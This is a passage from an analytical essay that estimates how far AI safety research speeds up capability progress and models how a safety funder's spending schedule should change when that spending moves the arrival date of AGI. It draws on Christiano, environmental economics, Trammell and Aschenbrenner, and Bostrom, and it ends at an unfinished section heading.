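It fails when advances in AI don't speed up some of the inputs. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, however capable the latest model is. For this reason, Christiano thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring AGI forward by only about six months. This suggests that even the small shifts in the table may be too large.

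The post makes a better point about responsibility. If every safety researcher dismisses their own contribution as tiny, the contributions can still add up. Christiano's formula already allows for this, because A covers the whole field.

### Could safety researchers beat capability researchers at their own job?

If B were above 1, safety researchers would advance capabilities more by accident than they would by working on them directly. Another forum commenter thought that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. On that assumption, if the safety researchers were equally good and all switched to capabilities, they would speed up progress by less than 10 percent. Their safety work could speed it up by more than that only if B were above 1.

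A value of 10 means that each safety researcher contributes ten times as much to capabilities as a capability researcher, which is hard to believe if the safety field is large. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety, more than half of all capability progress would be a by-product of their research. If only 1 percent did, the share would be about 9 percent, which is less implausible but still very large for an unintended effect.

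Companies can also assign capability researchers to safety research if it turns out to be the best way to improve their models. The post Christiano answered argues that markets are not that efficient, particularly when few people work at the cutting edge and commercial pressure is weak, as it was before ChatGPT. That reasonably explains how capability teams could overlook RLHF for years, but it is less convincing now that several very rich companies are competing to find any advantage.

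Part of the disagreement is about what counts as capability. In the debate where he gave his 1 percent ceiling, Christiano said that unreliability and confident false statements prevent many commercial uses of AI, so research that fixes them makes products more valuable. Another participant wanted to count only general abilities, such as prediction and planning. He or she could not name a leading model that interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) had made more accurate. A third participant pointed to a new model design that interpretability seemed to have inspired.

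An estimate of B will be too high if it counts all of a product's added value as capability progress, because only some of the extra revenue pays for capability research. Counting only general abilities leaves that revenue out.

### From researchers to compute

The AI Futures Project made a similar guess about compute in August 2026. It imagined a rule that applies once AI can fully automate coding. Each company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities. The project assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which implies a B of 5/25, or 0.2.

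This is twice Christiano's guess, but it is an input to a projection, and the AI Futures Project offers no evidence for it. The project proposed starting with a safety minimum of only 5 percent so that the rule would be tolerable even if B were 1.

The same B can have very different effects, depending on how much capability research there is. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, spillover doubles the effective capability compute from 5 to 10 percent. With the research elasticity of one half that Gan assumes, this makes capability progress 41 percent faster than without spillover. At Anthropic, safety received about 6 percent of research compute in the week the company measured. With a B of 0.2, the spillover is worth 1.2 percent of research compute, on top of the 94 percent that went to capabilities. This makes progress about 0.6 percent faster, which saves a little over two days a year.

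An error in B would therefore matter much more under the proposed rule than it does today. If the true value of B were 1, the rule would allow capability progress 2.4 times as fast as with no spillover. Publishing safety research could also increase the effect. If the 5 percent covers only what each company learns from its own safety research, three equal companies that read each other's published work could each gain up to 15 percent, assuming their findings don't overlap.

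Compute is probably a better basis for A than headcount, now that AI does so much of the research. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* in The Indian Express. But A and B have to use the same definition of safety research, and Anthropic's 6 percent leaves out work that advances safety and capability equally.

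Suppose purely safety-related work takes 6 percent of research compute and has a B of 0.05, while mixed work takes another 6 percent and has a B of 0.5. A × B is then 0.3 percent if we count only the pure work and 3.3 percent, or 11 times as much, if we count both. Combining Anthropic's 6 percent with a B based on famous mixed cases such as RLHF gives a meaningless answer.

### What one good idea can do

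All these estimates are averages, but research ideas vary in value and arrive unevenly. Rare breakthroughs matter most if progress depends heavily on ideas, and Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan has seen much more of the relevant data than outside forecasters. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with Christiano's correction.

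According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A method that makes training m times as efficient is therefore worth

365 · ln(m) / ln(6) days

of algorithmic progress. For a 10 percent improvement, this is 19 days. If algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, as *My picture of the present in AI* suggests, the idea is worth 12 to 16 days of progress overall. That is more than Christiano's corrected estimate allows the whole safety field in ten years, even if a tenth of all AI researchers work on safety.

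The comparison assumes that nobody else would have found the idea. If someone else would have found it later, most of the gain disappears at that point, unless AGI arrives first or capability teams use the time they saved to find something else.

After the correction, Christiano's formula gives the entire safety field an effect of only 0.03 to 0.3 percent, no more than the few tenths of a percent he attributed to his own work from 2017 to 2020. The comparison is not exact, because some of his work was on language models rather than safety, but it shows that one unusual researcher can matter as much as hundreds of typical ones.

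But capability research has breakthroughs too, which raise the standard that B compares safety research against. Rare successes support a higher B only if safety researchers produce more than their share of them. In *AMA Paul Christiano, alignment researcher*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, gave a reason to think they might. Christiano had said that he would be a small part of the field's effort even if he worked on capabilities full time. Barnes replied that if the safety community is right about AI risk, it is probably also right about some aspects of AI development that most researchers misunderstand, so its members could contribute as much as a much larger group.

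Christiano later argued that safety researchers have many interesting ideas but that most are irrelevant to progress, because the field has consistently overrated clever ideas and underrated spending money on larger models. Kaplan's account weakens this argument, though much of the algorithmic progress he describes may be small engineering improvements rather than clever ideas. Barnes's argument was probably stronger in 2021, when fewer AI researchers took AGI seriously.

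A reasonable working estimate is that each year of safety research brings AGI forward by one to five days through spillover. This assumes that safety is 6 to 10 percent of AI research, that B is between 0.1 and 0.3, and that a 1 percent increase in research effort speeds up progress by 0.3 to 0.5 percent. There is also a small chance that a single result brings AGI forward by several weeks. If the arrival rate would otherwise be 10 percent a year, the ordinary effect raises it to between 10.02 and 10.15 percent. This is almost negligible for someone who expects AGI in 2027, but it adds up to one to four months for someone who expects it in 2050.

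### How to measure B

There seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that traces how safety research feeds into capability progress, whether through citations, companies' adoption of methods or staff moves. The closest evidence is a set of figures, quoted in a forum debate, on alumni of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Of these alumni, 49 percent worked on AI alignment or control, 29 percent did alignment research independently and 1.4 percent worked on capabilities.

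If a programme trains 1,000 people and 1.4 percent of them join a field of 10,000 capability researchers, the field grows by 0.14 percent. By Christiano's ratio, this speeds up progress by about 0.04 percent, or four hours a year. If half of the trainees joined capability teams, the speed-up would be five and a half days a year. Both figures assume that the trainees would not have worked on capabilities anyway. The survey may also miss people who move later, and it does not measure how far trainees' ideas spread.

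Citations would be easy to count but hard to interpret. Researchers cite papers they never used, and companies rarely publish the full recipe for a frontier model. A useful study would need access to internal records. It could proceed as follows:

- Choose safety and capability projects at random from a company's records, including the failures, and classify them before looking at what became of them.
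- Find out which projects' methods the company used in its frontier models.
- Train smaller models with and without each of those methods to see how much compute it saves, then convert the saving into days of progress.
- Estimate how soon somebody else would have found the method. Unpublished methods are best for this, because rivals can't simply copy them from a paper.
- Divide the days saved by the cost of all the projects, separately for safety and capabilities. B is the ratio of the two results.

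A broad index of performance on many tasks would be a better measure of capability than pretraining loss, which scores how well a model predicts text. Pretraining loss is convenient, but as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage of training. A study that relied on it would therefore find that RLHF had no spillover.

The sample would also have to be large. Suppose a typical safety project has a B of 0.05, but one in 200 is a breakthrough that contributes as much to capabilities as 50 average capability projects. The true average B is then 0.3. A study of 100 safety projects has a 61 percent chance of including no breakthroughs, in which case its estimate of B would be 0.05. A study would need about 460 projects to have a 90 percent chance of including at least one breakthrough.

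Some of the necessary access may soon exist, because Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The measurements it already publishes do not cover spillover. The AI Futures Project has suggested that auditors estimate how much a company would gain from using the capability insights from its safety research in its frontier models. That estimate would be most of what the study needs.

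Publishing the results could speed up progress. When the company redacted much of METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what was driving its progress would risk giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A list of the safety methods that most improved capabilities would carry the same risk. Auditors could reduce this risk by publishing the overall value of B and keeping the list confidential.

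## How does the best spending schedule change when spending moves the arrival date?

If a funder knew that spillover from a research programme brought AGI forward by exactly three days a year, they would still have to decide whether to spend less, spend later, pay for different research or change nothing. That decision requires a model in which the arrival date depends on the spending schedule.

### Three ways to let spending move the date

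The most direct change to a fixed-timeline model is to let spending shift p(t), the distribution of arrival dates, as Cook and Corlouer suggested for influence. The only input is the number of days by which a programme moves AGI's arrival, and most existing estimates are in that form.

Moving a forecast earlier can put probability on dates that have already passed, however. If AGI has not arrived by 2030 and a new programme moves the whole distribution two years earlier, some of the probability lands in 2028 and 2029, when we know that AGI did not arrive. A modeller can avoid this by treating the original forecast as a clock. Let τ be the time on that clock, which normally advances by one year per year. AGI arrives when τ reaches the date on which it would have arrived under the original forecast. If safety research adds three days of progress a year, τ advances by about 1.008 years per year.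 The arrival rate becomes λ(τ) · dτ/dt, where λ is the original rate.

A modeller can also work with the arrival rate directly. Call it h, and let it depend on yearly research spending x or on the research stock R. If it depends on x, it returns to normal as soon as the spending stops. If it depends on R, past research keeps affecting it. The input is the change in the yearly chance of arrival per dollar or per unit of research. This version fits easily into Cook and Corlouer's equations, because

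p(t) = h(t) · e^(−H(t))

where H(t) is the sum of the arrival rate up to time t. The modeller only has to keep track of H alongside money, research and influence. But an arrival rate contains no account of what it takes to build AGI. Unless the modeller adds one, AGI is as likely to arrive next year if every capability researcher stops work as it is if they all carry on.

The most detailed option treats capability as a stock, C, that must reach a threshold, as Gan's compute model does. It can represent compute moving between safety and capability research, and stronger models speeding up later research. But it needs many more inputs, including the growth of compute, the research elasticity, how much a stronger model speeds up research, and how far away the threshold is.

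Nobody knows where the threshold for AGI lies, so a modeller might give it a probability distribution. If μ(C) is the chance of reaching AGI per unit of progress, the arrival rate is

h = μ(C) · dC/dt

The chance of arrival is zero while progress is stopped. If μ is constant, only the current pace of progress matters, and the model reduces to one in which the arrival rate depends on current spending.

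For example, suppose a safety project suddenly adds a month of capability progress. With a known threshold, AGI arrives a month sooner. With a constant μ of 10 percent per year of normal progress, there is a 0.8 percent chance that the extra month reaches the threshold immediately, in which case AGI arrives ten years sooner on average. Otherwise the expected wait doesn't change. AGI arrives about a month sooner on average in both cases, but a planner who uses a constant μ is guarding against a small chance of losing a lot of time.

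### The same problem in environmental economics

Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, with an environmental catastrophe in place of AGI. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, asked how much nuclear energy a society should use if radioactive waste becomes disastrous above some uncertain level. Using more makes people better off now but raises the probability of disaster, so society partly controls the risk.

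Cropper also considered a society that mines a resource without knowing how much of it exists. This closely resembles progress towards AGI with an unknown threshold, since each additional ton might be the last. If C is now the amount consumed each year, the best path satisfies

growth rate of C = [γ · (U/U′ − C) − δ] / η

Here γ is the chance of running out per ton mined, U is the benefit from consumption, U′ is the benefit of one more ton, δ is the discount rate and η measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. Discounting favours consuming now. The term with γ, which Cropper calls a "conservation motive", favours postponing consumption, because mining less now makes it less likely that the resource runs out soon.

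Suppose the benefit is the square root of consumption and the discount rate is 3 percent. With no risk of running out, consumption should fall by 6 percent a year. It should fall by only 2 percent a year if the current chance of running out is 2 percent a year, and rise by 2 percent a year if that chance is 4 percent.

Later economists made the yearly risk depend on accumulated damage. In Clarke and Reed (1994), *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, the risk of an irreversible catastrophe increases or stays the same as the concentration of pollution rises. This corresponds to an arrival rate that depends on the research stock.

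Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, instead assumed that a fixed but unknown level of pollution triggers the event. They found a range of pollution levels at which the best policy is to hold pollution where it is, because a level that has not yet triggered the event is safe to stay at, while any higher level might not be. A planner who ignores the risk would aim for a single level. For AI, pausing capability progress removes the chance of arrival if AGI requires an unknown amount of further progress, but not if AGI simply has some chance of arriving each year.

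*Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) explains why this literature often finds effects in both directions. For example, if fishers cannot affect the chance that their fishery collapses, the risk works like a higher discount rate, and they should catch more fish now because any they leave may be lost. If a larger stock makes collapse less likely, they also have a reason to catch fewer, so the overall effect is ambiguous.

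In their illustrative fishery, fish multiply fastest when the stock is at half its natural maximum. With a discount rate of 5 percent and no risk of collapse, the best stock is 47.5 percent of the maximum. A fixed 10 percent yearly chance of collapse lowers this to 42.5 percent. If a larger stock makes collapse less likely, the best stock returns to 47.5 percent when each additional tenth of the maximum cuts the yearly chance by about 0.6 percentage points. At that point, the incentive to catch more fish before a collapse and the incentive to leave more to make one less likely cancel out, although the risk still makes the fishery less valuable. Something similar happens with safety spending.

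### When should a funder spend another dollar?

The method also applies to AI safety, but the event in environmental models is nearly always bad, whereas the arrival of AGI may go well or badly. The model therefore has to account for whether AGI would go better if it arrived later.

Let Q be the chance of success if AGI arrives now. Let V be the chance of success, under the best spending plan from here on, if AGI has not arrived yet. V depends on the date, the money M and the research stock R. Over a short time Δt, AGI arrives with probability h·Δt and the outcome is worth Q. Otherwise the funder continues with slightly different amounts of money and research. Therefore

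V(now) = max over x of [h·Δt·Q + (1 − h·Δt)·V(after Δt)]

Write V_R for the value of one more unit of research, V_M for the value of one more dollar, V_t for the direct effect of time passing, and Ṙ and Ṁ for the rates at which research and money change. As Δt shrinks towards zero, the equation becomes

0 = max over x of [h·(Q − V) + V_R·Ṙ + V_M·Ṁ + V_t]

Polasky and colleagues use an equation of the same form, with the value of the fishery before and after collapse in place of V and Q. This version leaves out the discount rate, which does not change the spending condition.

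With a fixed arrival rate, the funder should increase spending until

V_R · (∂Ṙ/∂x) = V_M

The left side is the value of the research that another dollar buys, and the right side is the value of keeping that dollar. The funder should spend more now if the research is worth more, and save the dollar if it is worth less.

If the arrival rate depends on current spending, the condition becomes

V_R · (∂Ṙ/∂x) + (∂h/∂x) · (Q − V) = V_M

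The new term multiplies the change in the arrival rate by Q − V, the gain or loss from an immediate arrival. When waiting helps, V is above Q, so spillover makes spending less valuable because it raises h, and research that causes a delay is more valuable because it lowers h. If V were below Q, both effects would reverse. If V equals Q, moving the date slightly has no value.

For example, suppose an extra $100 million of research raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points through better preparedness, but also raises this year's chance of arrival by 0.1 points. If V is 0.2 above Q, the earlier arrival lowers the chance of success by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 points, so the research loses a fifth of its value. If the research instead lowered this year's chance of arrival by 0.1 points, it would be worth a fifth more. These effects are deliberately large compared with the previous section's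 estimate for all safety research together.

Environmental economists use an actual tax for the same purpose. In Tsur and Zemel (2008), *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, people in an unregulated economy take account of the chance of abrupt climate change but not of how their own emissions affect it. The best "hazard tax" corrects this, and it is zero if emissions cannot affect the hazard. In the paper's model, a growing economy should eventually stop emitting, but without the tax it ends up emitting as much as it can. The economy can stop emitting because it can switch to clean energy. Spillover-free research would play the same role for a safety funder.

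This applies to small donors too, because the tax per dollar is the same for them as for large donors. One small grant barely moves the arrival date, but the research it funds also does proportionally less good. A donor who wants AGI to go well for everyone has to count all the harm from moving the arrival date, unlike a household that ignores its effect on the climate because other people bear nearly all of the harm.

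### One-off and lasting effects

The condition above is for an effect that stops when the spending stops. If the arrival rate depends on accumulated research instead, the simpler condition, V_R · (∂Ṙ/∂x) = V_M, still holds, but V_R is lower because it now includes the future cost of the spillover. With a constant arrival rate, a discount rate of d and research that becomes useless at a rate of δ a year,

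V_R = [h·Q_R − h_R·(V − Q)] / (h + d + δ)

if the term in square brackets stays constant. Q_R is how much one more unit of research raises the chance of success if AGI arrives now, and h_R is how much it raises the arrival rate. A modeller who takes V_R from a fixed-timeline model and puts it into the simple condition will therefore miss the tax completely.

Lasting effects can do much more harm. Suppose the same $100 million programme permanently raises the yearly chance of arrival by 0.1 points. With an arrival rate of 10 percent and a discount rate of 2 percent, the loss is 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17 points. This exceeds the 0.1-point benefit, so the funder should not pay for the research.

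The loss is much smaller if other people would soon have had the same effect. If half of the remaining increase in the arrival rate disappears each year, the increase fades at a rate of 0.69 a year and the loss is 0.02/0.81, or about 0.025 points, only slightly more than the loss from an effect lasting one year. For research that would otherwise be worth funding, how soon others would catch up may therefore matter as much as the size of the initial spillover.

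The best schedule also depends on the type of effect. A single published method mostly moves capability ahead by a fixed number of days, while training someone who joins a capability team, or starting a company that attracts new investment, can raise the pace of progress for years.

### A two-period example

An example with two periods shows how the tax affects the schedule. A funder has a budget of 1 and earns no interest. The funder spends x in the first period and the rest in the second. AGI arrives at the end of the first period with probability p, and otherwise at the end of the second. The chance of success is

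0.1 + 0.5 × (sum of the square roots of spending in each period so far)

The square roots mean that spending four times as much in one period only doubles the research. If AGI arrives early, the unspent money has done no good. The overall chance of success is therefore

U = 0.1 + 0.5·√x + 0.5·(1 − p)·√(1 − x)

If p is fixed, the best first-period spending is

x = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)²)

The table compares a fixed p of 0.3 with cases in which first-period research makes an early arrival more or less likely.

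| How spending affects early arrival | Best first-period spending | Resulting chance of early arrival | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect: p = 0.3 | 0.671 | 0.300 | 0.710 |
| Spillover: p = 0.3 + 0.1x | 0.672 | 0.367 | 0.691 |
| Delay: p = 0.3 − 0.1x | 0.670 | 0.233 | 0.730 |

The best schedule is almost the same in all three cases, although the chance of success differs by nearly 4 percentage points between spillover and delay.

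In the spillover case, another unit of first-period spending would raise the chance of success by 0.305 through research. V exceeds Q by 0.286, which is what the saved money would achieve in the second period. The tax is therefore 0.1 × 0.286, or 0.029, which leaves spending with a net value of 0.276. Saving the money is worth the same amount, so the funder has no reason to change the plan.

Without spillover, both sides of this comparison would be about 0.305. Spillover therefore reduces the value of early research by about 9 percent, but it reduces the value of saved money by almost exactly as much, because the funder is less likely to get to spend it.

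Suppose a forecaster correctly reports that the chance of early arrival is 0.367, and the funder assumes that spending doesn't affect it. The funder then spends 0.714 in the first period instead of 0.672, and the chance of success falls by about 0.0005. If the forecaster keeps updating the forecast and the funder keeps adjusting the schedule, first-period spending settles at 0.717. The funder spends too early because they respond to the shorter timelines without realising that their spending helps cause them.

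Even so, this planning mistake barely lowers the chance of success. The spillover itself lowers it by 0.019, nearly 40 times as much. Small departures from the best schedule usually do little harm, because near that schedule an extra dollar raises the chance of success by almost the same amount in either period.

The spillover matters more when a funder chooses what research to buy. In this example, research with no spillover does as well as research with spillover if it is about 3 percent less productive. The funder should prefer the research with no spillover if it is only 1 percent less productive, but should accept the spillover if the gap is 10 percent.

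Even this 3 percent is probably too high for typical safety research. In the example, spillover raises the chance of early arrival by 22 percent, from 0.300 to 0.367, but the previous section's working estimate is that it raises the arrival rate by only 0.2 to 1.5 percent. If the chance of early arrival rises in the same proportion, from 0.3000 to between 0.3006 and 0.3045, the funder should give up only about 0.03 to 0.2 percent of the research's productivity to avoid the spillover. For an unusual project with a large or lasting effect on capabilities, giving up much more productivity could be justified.

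### Why the schedule hardly moves

Spillover has two opposing effects on the best schedule. It shortens timelines, which favours early spending and on its own would raise first-period spending from 0.671 to 0.714. But early spending is also what shortens the timelines, which favours spending later and brings first-period spending back down to 0.672. If research delays AGI instead, both effects reverse.

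They cancel almost exactly because of the numbers in the example. The loss from spillover is the extra chance of early arrival multiplied by what the unspent money would have achieved:

loss = 0.1x × 0.5·√(1 − x)

The loss is largest when first-period spending is exactly two thirds. Spending less reduces the spillover, and spending more leaves less money to be wasted by an early arrival. With a fixed p of 0.3, the best first-period spending happens to be 0.671, so the funder starts almost at the peak, where a small move in either direction barely changes the loss.

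The schedule changes more with other numbers. In each row of the next table, first-period spending still raises the chance of early arrival by 0.1x. The arrows show the change from fixed timelines to timelines with spillover.

| Version of the example | Best first-period spending | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.671 → 0.672 | 0.710 → 0.691 |
| Early arrival less likely (p starts at 0.1) | 0.552 → 0.530 | 0.773 → 0.754 |
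| Early arrival more likely (p starts at 0.6) | 0.862 → 0.902 | 0.639 → 0.623 |
| Returns to spending diminish faster (exponent 0.3) | 0.625 → 0.589 | 0.795 → 0.772 |
| Other people's research adds 0.1 in the second period | 0.671 → 0.654 | 0.780 → 0.754 |
| Money keeps its value after an early arrival, which costs a fixed 0.25 | 0.500 → 0.465 | 0.732 → 0.720 |
| Success follows an S-shaped curve | 0.679 → 0.634 | 0.644 → 0.597 |

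Spillover can lead the funder to spend more at first if an early arrival is already likely. In that case, the funder has planned to keep little money for the second period, and spending more of it now reduces what an early arrival would waste. When early arrival is unlikely, the funder does better by saving more for the second period.

The exponent of 0.3 is Cook and Corlouer's best guess for research, so their assumption about returns would favour spending later. With returns diminishing this quickly, even the small sum the funder has left at the end would buy a useful amount of research, so it is worth protecting the time to spend it.

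Research by other people has a similar effect. In the original example, extra time is valuable only because the funder still has money to spend. If academics and AI companies also make safety progress in the second period, an early arrival loses that progress too, however the funder divides the budget. Spending more at first then reduces only part of the loss, so the case for caution is stronger. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out other people's research, which they consider probably its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. Adding endogenous timelines without fixing this could understate the harm of bringing AGI forward.

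The assumption that leftover money becomes useless also matters. If the funder can use it equally well after AGI, shorter timelines are no longer a reason to spend early. If an early arrival is still harmful, for example because society has had less time to prepare, then spillover is only a reason to delay spending. This matches what Polasky and colleagues found for a fishery that keeps its existing fish after the event but grows more slowly. A fixed risk does not change how much the fishers should catch, but a risk they can reduce always makes them more cautious.

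A three-period model shows what happens when spillover lasts. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of each of the first two periods with probability 0.3, if it has not arrived already. With fixed timelines, the funder should divide the budget into 58, 28 and 14 percent. If spending in each period raises only that period's chance of arrival (a one-off effect), by 0.1 times the amount spent, the division stays the same to the nearest percentage point. If first-period spending also raises the second period's chance (a lasting effect), the best division is 57, 30 and 12 percent (rounded). The chance of success falls from 0.758 with fixed timelines to 0.731 with one-off effects and 0.725 with lasting ones. To avoid the spillover, the funder should accept research that is 4 percent less productive in the one-off case and 5 percent less productive in the lasting case.

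### An S-shaped success curve

The examples above mostly assume that each unit of research adds the same amount to the chance of success, whereas Cook and Corlouer use an S-shaped curve.

The last row of the table uses such a curve, with even odds of success when the sum of the square roots of spending reaches 1.1, and a steepness of 6 in these units. At the end of the first period, the funder is still near the bottom of the steep part and most of the gain will come in the second period, so an early arrival is especially harmful. Spillover lowers the chance of success by 4.6 percentage points, more than twice as much as in the original example, and moves almost 5 percent of the budget to the second period.

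The effect could also be much smaller. Suppose the funder spends two thirds of the budget at first. If the problem is so easy that a total of 0.2 gives even odds of success, first-period research has already nearly solved it, and the same spillover lowers the chance of success by about 0.2 percentage points. If the problem is so hard that even odds need a total of 2.5, success is very unlikely whenever AGI arrives, and the spillover lowers the chance by about 0.01 percentage points. A funder who thinks safety is either nearly solved or very unlikely to be solved has little reason to worry about small changes in timelines.

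An S-shaped curve can also produce two very different plans, neither of which can be improved by a small change. A funder with little money might spend steadily for modest gains, or save for years in the hope of reaching the steep part of the curve. If AGI becomes more likely to arrive before the funder has saved enough, the funder might have to switch plans completely. The funder can't use the simple spending condition to choose between the plans, because it only checks whether moving one more dollar would help.

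Cropper ran into the same difficulty with pollution. A society might settle at a low level of pollution and consumption or at a high level of both, because in a very polluted world a small clean-up does little to reduce the danger. Planners have to compare the total value of each path, and which path is better can depend on the initial level of pollution. Similarly, a modeller who adds endogenous timelines to Cook and Corlouer's model should try several very different starting schedules.

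### Separate budgets for research and influence

A single safety budget hides the fact that different kinds of spending can move the date in opposite directions. If u is spending on research and w is spending on influence, each has its own condition:

V_R · (∂Ṙ/∂u) + (∂h/∂u) · (Q − V) = V_M

V_I · (∂İ/∂w) + (∂h/∂w) · (Q − V) = V_M

When delaying AGI helps, counting the effect on its arrival date lowers the value of safety research that also advances capabilities and raises the value of influence spending that delays AGI. The best mix then shifts towards influence, as Cook and Corlouer expected, even if the total spent each year barely changes.

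In the original example with a fixed p of 0.3, another unit of first-period research is worth 0.305, and preventing an early arrival is worth 0.287. Influence that only delays AGI is therefore as good as research if each 1 percent of the budget reduces the chance of early arrival by about 1.06 percentage points. That is more than ten times the effect of research in the delay case above. Influence that also improves how a company builds AGI would need to cause less delay.

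The benefit also depends on how long the influence lasts. With an arrival rate of 10 percent a year and a discount rate of 2 percent, using influence that fades at Cook's rate of 25 percent a year to lower the arrival rate is worth as much as holding that rate down for 2.7 years, or 1/(0.25 + 0.10 + 0.02). If the influence produces a permanent law with the same initial effect, it is worth 8.3 years, or 1/(0.10 + 0.02). These figures assume that the gap between V and Q stays constant, but they suggest that a funder should pay much more for a durable rule than for a temporary promise.

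The research and influence budgets also affect each other. De Zeeuw and Zemel (2012), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, study a related choice between cutting pollution and adapting in advance to a sudden change that makes pollution more harmful. The planner cannot affect when the change comes, so both measures only limit the harm. A planner who can pay for adaptation should pollute more even before buying it, because the change is expected to do less harm. De Zeeuw and Zemel conclude that planners have to choose the two policies together.

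In AI safety, research and delay can at first make each other more valuable. In the two-period example, preventing an early arrival is worth 0.5·√(1 − x), so a funder who has already spent the whole budget (x = 1) gains nothing from the extra time. A funder who pays for delay should therefore keep enough money for research during that time, unless others will do the research. Later, research can make delay less valuable. Once more work would hardly raise the chance of success, Q is close to V, and paying to postpone AGI achieves very little.

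## What is an extra month before advanced AI worth?

Most of the examples above assume that AGI goes better if it arrives later, which makes Q − V negative. People who have modelled the question disagree about whether later is better. Extra time allows more safety research, but it also prolongs existing dangers and delays the benefits of advanced AI.

### Danger per month and danger per step

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, more likely in the long run. The paper distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk is the danger of being at a certain level of technology, and it accumulates for as long as the world stays there. For example, once AI can help terrorists design a virus, the danger lasts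 until better defences exist. Transition risk is the danger of moving to a new level, as when a developer first runs a model whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Leaving out policy, their catastrophe hazard at technology level A is

hazard = v^ζ · f(A)

where v is the speed of progress, f(A) is how dangerous that level is, and ζ measures how strongly the hazard depends on speed. Passing through a level takes time proportional to 1/v, so each level adds v^(ζ − 1) · f(A) to the total.

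Suppose AI has to pass through 24 dangerous levels, and the hazard is 0.5 percent a month when it passes one level a month. The table shows the effect of halving that speed.

| Type of risk | Chance of catastrophe over 24 months | Chance at half speed, over 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| State risk (ζ = 0) | 11.3% | 21.3% |
| Transition risk, equally dangerous at any speed (ζ = 1) | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Transition risk, more dangerous when hurried (ζ = 2) | 11.3% | 5.8% |

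Delay therefore nearly doubles the risk in the first case and nearly halves it in the last. The last case might apply if developers release new systems faster than anyone can test them.

Both types of risk can be present at once. If we add a state risk of 0.1 percent a month to the last row, the chance of catastrophe is 13.4 percent over 24 months and falls to a minimum of 10.2 percent at about 54 months. An extra month reduces the risk until then and increases it afterwards. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the speed that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

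A permanent halt affects risk differently from a slowdown. Under state risk, stopping at a dangerous level makes catastrophe eventually certain, but if there is only transition risk, a halt is the safest path because the remaining steps never happen.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard may rise and then fall as technology advances. Faster growth would then bring the safer period forward. In one of their illustrations, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65 to 65.7 percent.

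This result is weak evidence about capability spillover, because it assumes that all technologies speed up together and that governments respond well. Spillover speeds up AI without speeding up vaccines or legislation. In the paper's counterexample, which is closer to that situation, protective policies and tools improve with calendar time, so the hazard is A/(1 + t)². Civilisation then has a 14 percent chance of surviving indefinitely if A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, and no chance if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5.

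### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a different harm from delay. He takes a person-affecting stance, counting only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, or more than 5 million a month, and he thinks superintelligent AI could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

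He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

Developers can also wait while safety improves. If P is the chance of catastrophe at launch, another year of waiting raises life expectancy only if it lowers P by more than

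m₀ · (1 − P) − m₁

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. At a risk of 20 percent, a month of delay has to lower the risk by at least 0.16 percentage points to be worthwhile.

The best length of wait depends on how fast safety improves. The next table uses the same life expectancies and a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a constant proportion each year.

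| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Bostrom likewise finds that waiting achieves too little if safety improves very slowly, and that a short wait is enough if it improves very quickly.

He also expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system before wide deployment, rather than study only weaker ones, and can use it to help with the research. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause, often for months or a few years. In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

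Much of the advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which is an assumption. The plan also requires that someone can pause once AGI exists, when commercial and military pressure to use it may be strongest. Bostrom accepts that pauses can backfire. People may refuse a later pause if they see an early one achieve nothing, and AI may advance abruptly after a pause if hardware keeps improving during it. He says his results do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

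Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much longer delays, because extinction would prevent all those future lives, while ordinary deaths would not. Suppose dangers other than AI carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. If the risk from AI is 20 percent and survival is all that matters, a month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than 0.007 percentage points, about a twenty-fourth of the person-affecting threshold. Much of the disagreement about timing is therefore about whether to count the lives of future people.

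### Jones on when to stop and what to spend

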